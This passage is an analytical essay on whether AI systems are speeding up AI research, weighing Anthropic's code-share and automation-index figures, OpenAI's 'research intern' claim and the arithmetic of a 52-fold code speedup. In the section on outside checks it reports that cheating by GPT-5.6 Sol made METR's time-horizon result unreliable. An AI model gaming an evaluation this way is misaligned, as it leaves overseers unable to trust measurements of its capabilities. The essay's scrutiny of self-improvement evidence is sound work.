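*When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Two different changes could produce that share. Engineers who used to write 100 lines might now write 20 and leave 80 to Claude, which would save them a lot of work. Or they might still write 100 lines while Claude adds 400, which would save them no work, though the extra code might be useful. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, far more code led to only slightly more releases.

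Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings, which might overstate Claude's share of the work. If the models had often misclassified human-led work as Claude's in February, the index would have been well above 1% that month. But such errors could have become more common since then, for example if agents now write more of the records that the models read. The rise is probably real, but the index's exact level is less certain.

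Even taken at face value, the 26% figure is compatible with Anthropic's finding that research has not doubled in speed. If Claude's share of the work used to take 26% of people's time and now takes none, the same research takes 74% as long, so it goes 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because people still supervise Claude, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

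On 6 September 2026, three days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers Astra the intern he had been waiting for.

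The agent still needs a good deal of help. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in over half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that the agent completed successfully. That share excludes failed tasks. If the agent had succeeded on 60% of all such tasks, for example, it would have completed fewer than 30% correctly and without help.

The intern and the mid-career engineer in the High threshold are hard to compare because OpenAI defines the intern by the tasks it can do and the threshold by how much researchers benefit. Although an intern sounds far more junior, a system that reliably did several days' work for every researcher might well meet both definitions.

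### Why a 52-fold gain can shrink to 1.24

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had sped up one piece of model-training code by a factor of about 52. The figure compares how fast the code runs before and after Claude's changes, so it does not directly measure how much faster Anthropic's researchers work.

Suppose that running this code takes up 20 days of a 100-day project. At 52 times the speed, the 20 days shrink to about nine hours, but the other 80 days remain. In general, if a step takes a share p of the project and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by the factor

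1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

If a step takes 20% of a project's time (p = 0.2) and AI makes it 52 times faster (s = 52), the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.8 + 0.0038) = 1.24. Even if the step took no time, the factor would be only 1.25. Doubling the project's speed requires removing half of its total time, so speeding up a single step that takes less than half of that time is not enough.

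An obvious reply is that agents may speed up the other steps too. They can read papers, set up experiments, look for bugs and analyse results. Modest gains on these steps add up to more than another huge gain on the first one:

| Speed-up of the other 80% | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| None | 1.24 times |
| 1.25 times | 1.55 times |
| 1.6 times | 1.98 times |
| 2 times | 2.48 times |

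Agents could therefore meet Anthropic's twofold criterion without another dramatic speedup if they made the rest of the work about 1.6 times faster. The formula also assumes that researchers carry on with the same project. When one step takes almost no time, they may choose projects that use more of it, such as running many small experiments to avoid one expensive mistake. Some steps are hard to speed up, however. A large training run needs a certain amount of computing power, no matter how quickly the code is written.

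A breakdown of where researchers' time goes and how much of it agents save at each step would be a better guide than the 52-fold figure. The work should be timed rather than estimated by the researchers, because the developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

### Is research already accelerating?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI expects progress to continue and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The rise in Anthropic's index from under 1% to 26% in six months fits this view, as does the fact that some of OpenAI's tests became too easy to be useful within a year.

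Naam sees no clear rise in OpenAI's chart of agents' results on real research tasks. His rough estimate of the agents' 80% time horizon, about 15 minutes, seems hard to reconcile with an AI intern that can do several days' work.

Part of the difference comes from the success rate. METR's 50% horizons were roughly four to eleven times as long as its 80% horizons, so Naam's estimate implies a 50% horizon of 1 to 2.75 hours, still far short of several days. Human help probably explains more of the difference, because a researcher who corrects an agent every hour or so can get days of work out of it, even if the agent would usually fail alone.

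Amodei's word "starting" and Anthropic's finding that research has not doubled in speed can both be accurate if agents already save researchers time but still need frequent correction.

Whether early gains lead to much larger ones depends on feedback loops, which Cunningham and colleagues examined in September 2026. A new model speeds up research, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. Suppose a model makes research 25% faster. If the next improvement takes 10% more work than the last, it arrives in 1.1 / 1.25 = 88% of the time the last one took, and progress accelerates. If it takes 40% more work, it needs 112% of the time, and progress slows. The companies' figures bear only on the speedup and don't show how quickly research is getting harder.

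### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have examined very little of this evidence. OpenAI's debugging tasks come from private research, which makes them realistic and protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty tasks the way they did with SWE-bench. The code share, the 52-fold speed-up, the automation index and the intern claim are also the companies' own measurements.

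METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. Because cheating had made the model's time horizon unreliable, METR also considered other test results and incident reports from OpenAI, according to OpenAI's summary. It judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. This outside opinion is valuable, but it concerns a level of capability close to the Critical threshold. A model that is far from fully automating research could still help as much as a mid-career engineer.

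The self-improvement section of Astra's system card lists no outside evaluation. The essay on OpenAI's red line criticizes the same omission for GPT-5.5 and notes that self-improvement was the only one of OpenAI's three risk categories without an outside evaluator.

The system cards include one outside test of research skill, listed under biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asks agents to rebuild biological AI models from published papers and measures how close they come to the published performance. A version of Astra trained without the usual refusals reached 83%, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. In July, however, OpenAI reported 85% on this test for a version of GPT-5.6 without such safeguards. The versions or the tasks may have differed, but the two GPT-5.6 results are 16 points apart, more than the 14-point gain credited to Astra.

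Of the outside studies, the one by Kirgis and colleagues comes closest to open-ended AI research. Its reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, but the study tested neither Astra nor the companies' internal tools.
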